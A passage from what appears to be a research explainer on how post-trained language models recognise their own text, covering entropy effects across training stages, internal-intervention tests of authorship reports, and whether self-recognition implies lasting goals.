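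Asvin G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text "across model families and size classes." That ratio can't apply to every comparison in the study, because when models read answers to the same questions, the advantage for their own text was close to zero at about two billion parameters. The advantage grew with model size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

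After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 showed the effect only when the text appeared in the assistant's part of a conversation. Elsewhere, the model was less certain about its own text than about other models' text. The effect appeared in every position after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer the better of two given replies. Reinforcement learning on checked answers then made the effect larger.

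The first two of these stages did not train the model on replies it had just generated. Asvin G. and Lindsey were surprised that training without such replies was enough to produce recognition, and they think training on a model's own actions might produce a different kind.

They interpret the results as a shift from simulation to "enaction", meaning that the model treats its output as its own actions, which determine what it reads next. Some of their other experiments support this. They asked models to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, and made similar requests about sports, inventions and other topics. Across 50 attempts at each request, the post-trained model chose from a much narrower range than the base model did. When the researchers began the post-trained model's reply with a different choice, its entropy rose for the rest of the reply, even though the same model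 had written that opening in answer to another prompt.

In a further test, the researchers asked the model whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. They then replaced the network's internal record of the user's request with its record of a request for a specific topic, such as haggis. For all eight topics, this could make the model wrongly report that somebody else had written the beginning. The model seems to have compared its answer with an intention stored while it was reading the request. In the game of twenty questions described by Shanahan and colleagues, by contrast, a model has chosen no object until it names one. They were describing base models, and post-trained models appear to make some choices earlier.

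A less agent-like mechanism could explain part of the change in entropy. The network represents how surprising the latest token was, and strengthening this representation made the next prediction less certain. The tokens a model generates are seldom surprising under its own predictions, so those predictions could become more certain with each token. Even the base model's predictions became more certain over time when the sampling settings favoured likely tokens. In conversations, the post-trained model's entropy also fell after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected, which this mechanism alone does not explain.

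When the researchers altered only the part of the model's internal activity that represents surprise and entropy, its answers about who wrote its text did not change, so those answers depended on a different mechanism. These results may not all come from a single self-recognition ability.

None of the experiments tested whether a model has lasting goals. When told to write as a pirate or a scientist, each of the five models still had the lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was strongest for the default assistant, so that character does have a special place in the network. But a model can recognise text it wrote as a pirate without having a pirate's goals, or any goals that would outlast the prompt.
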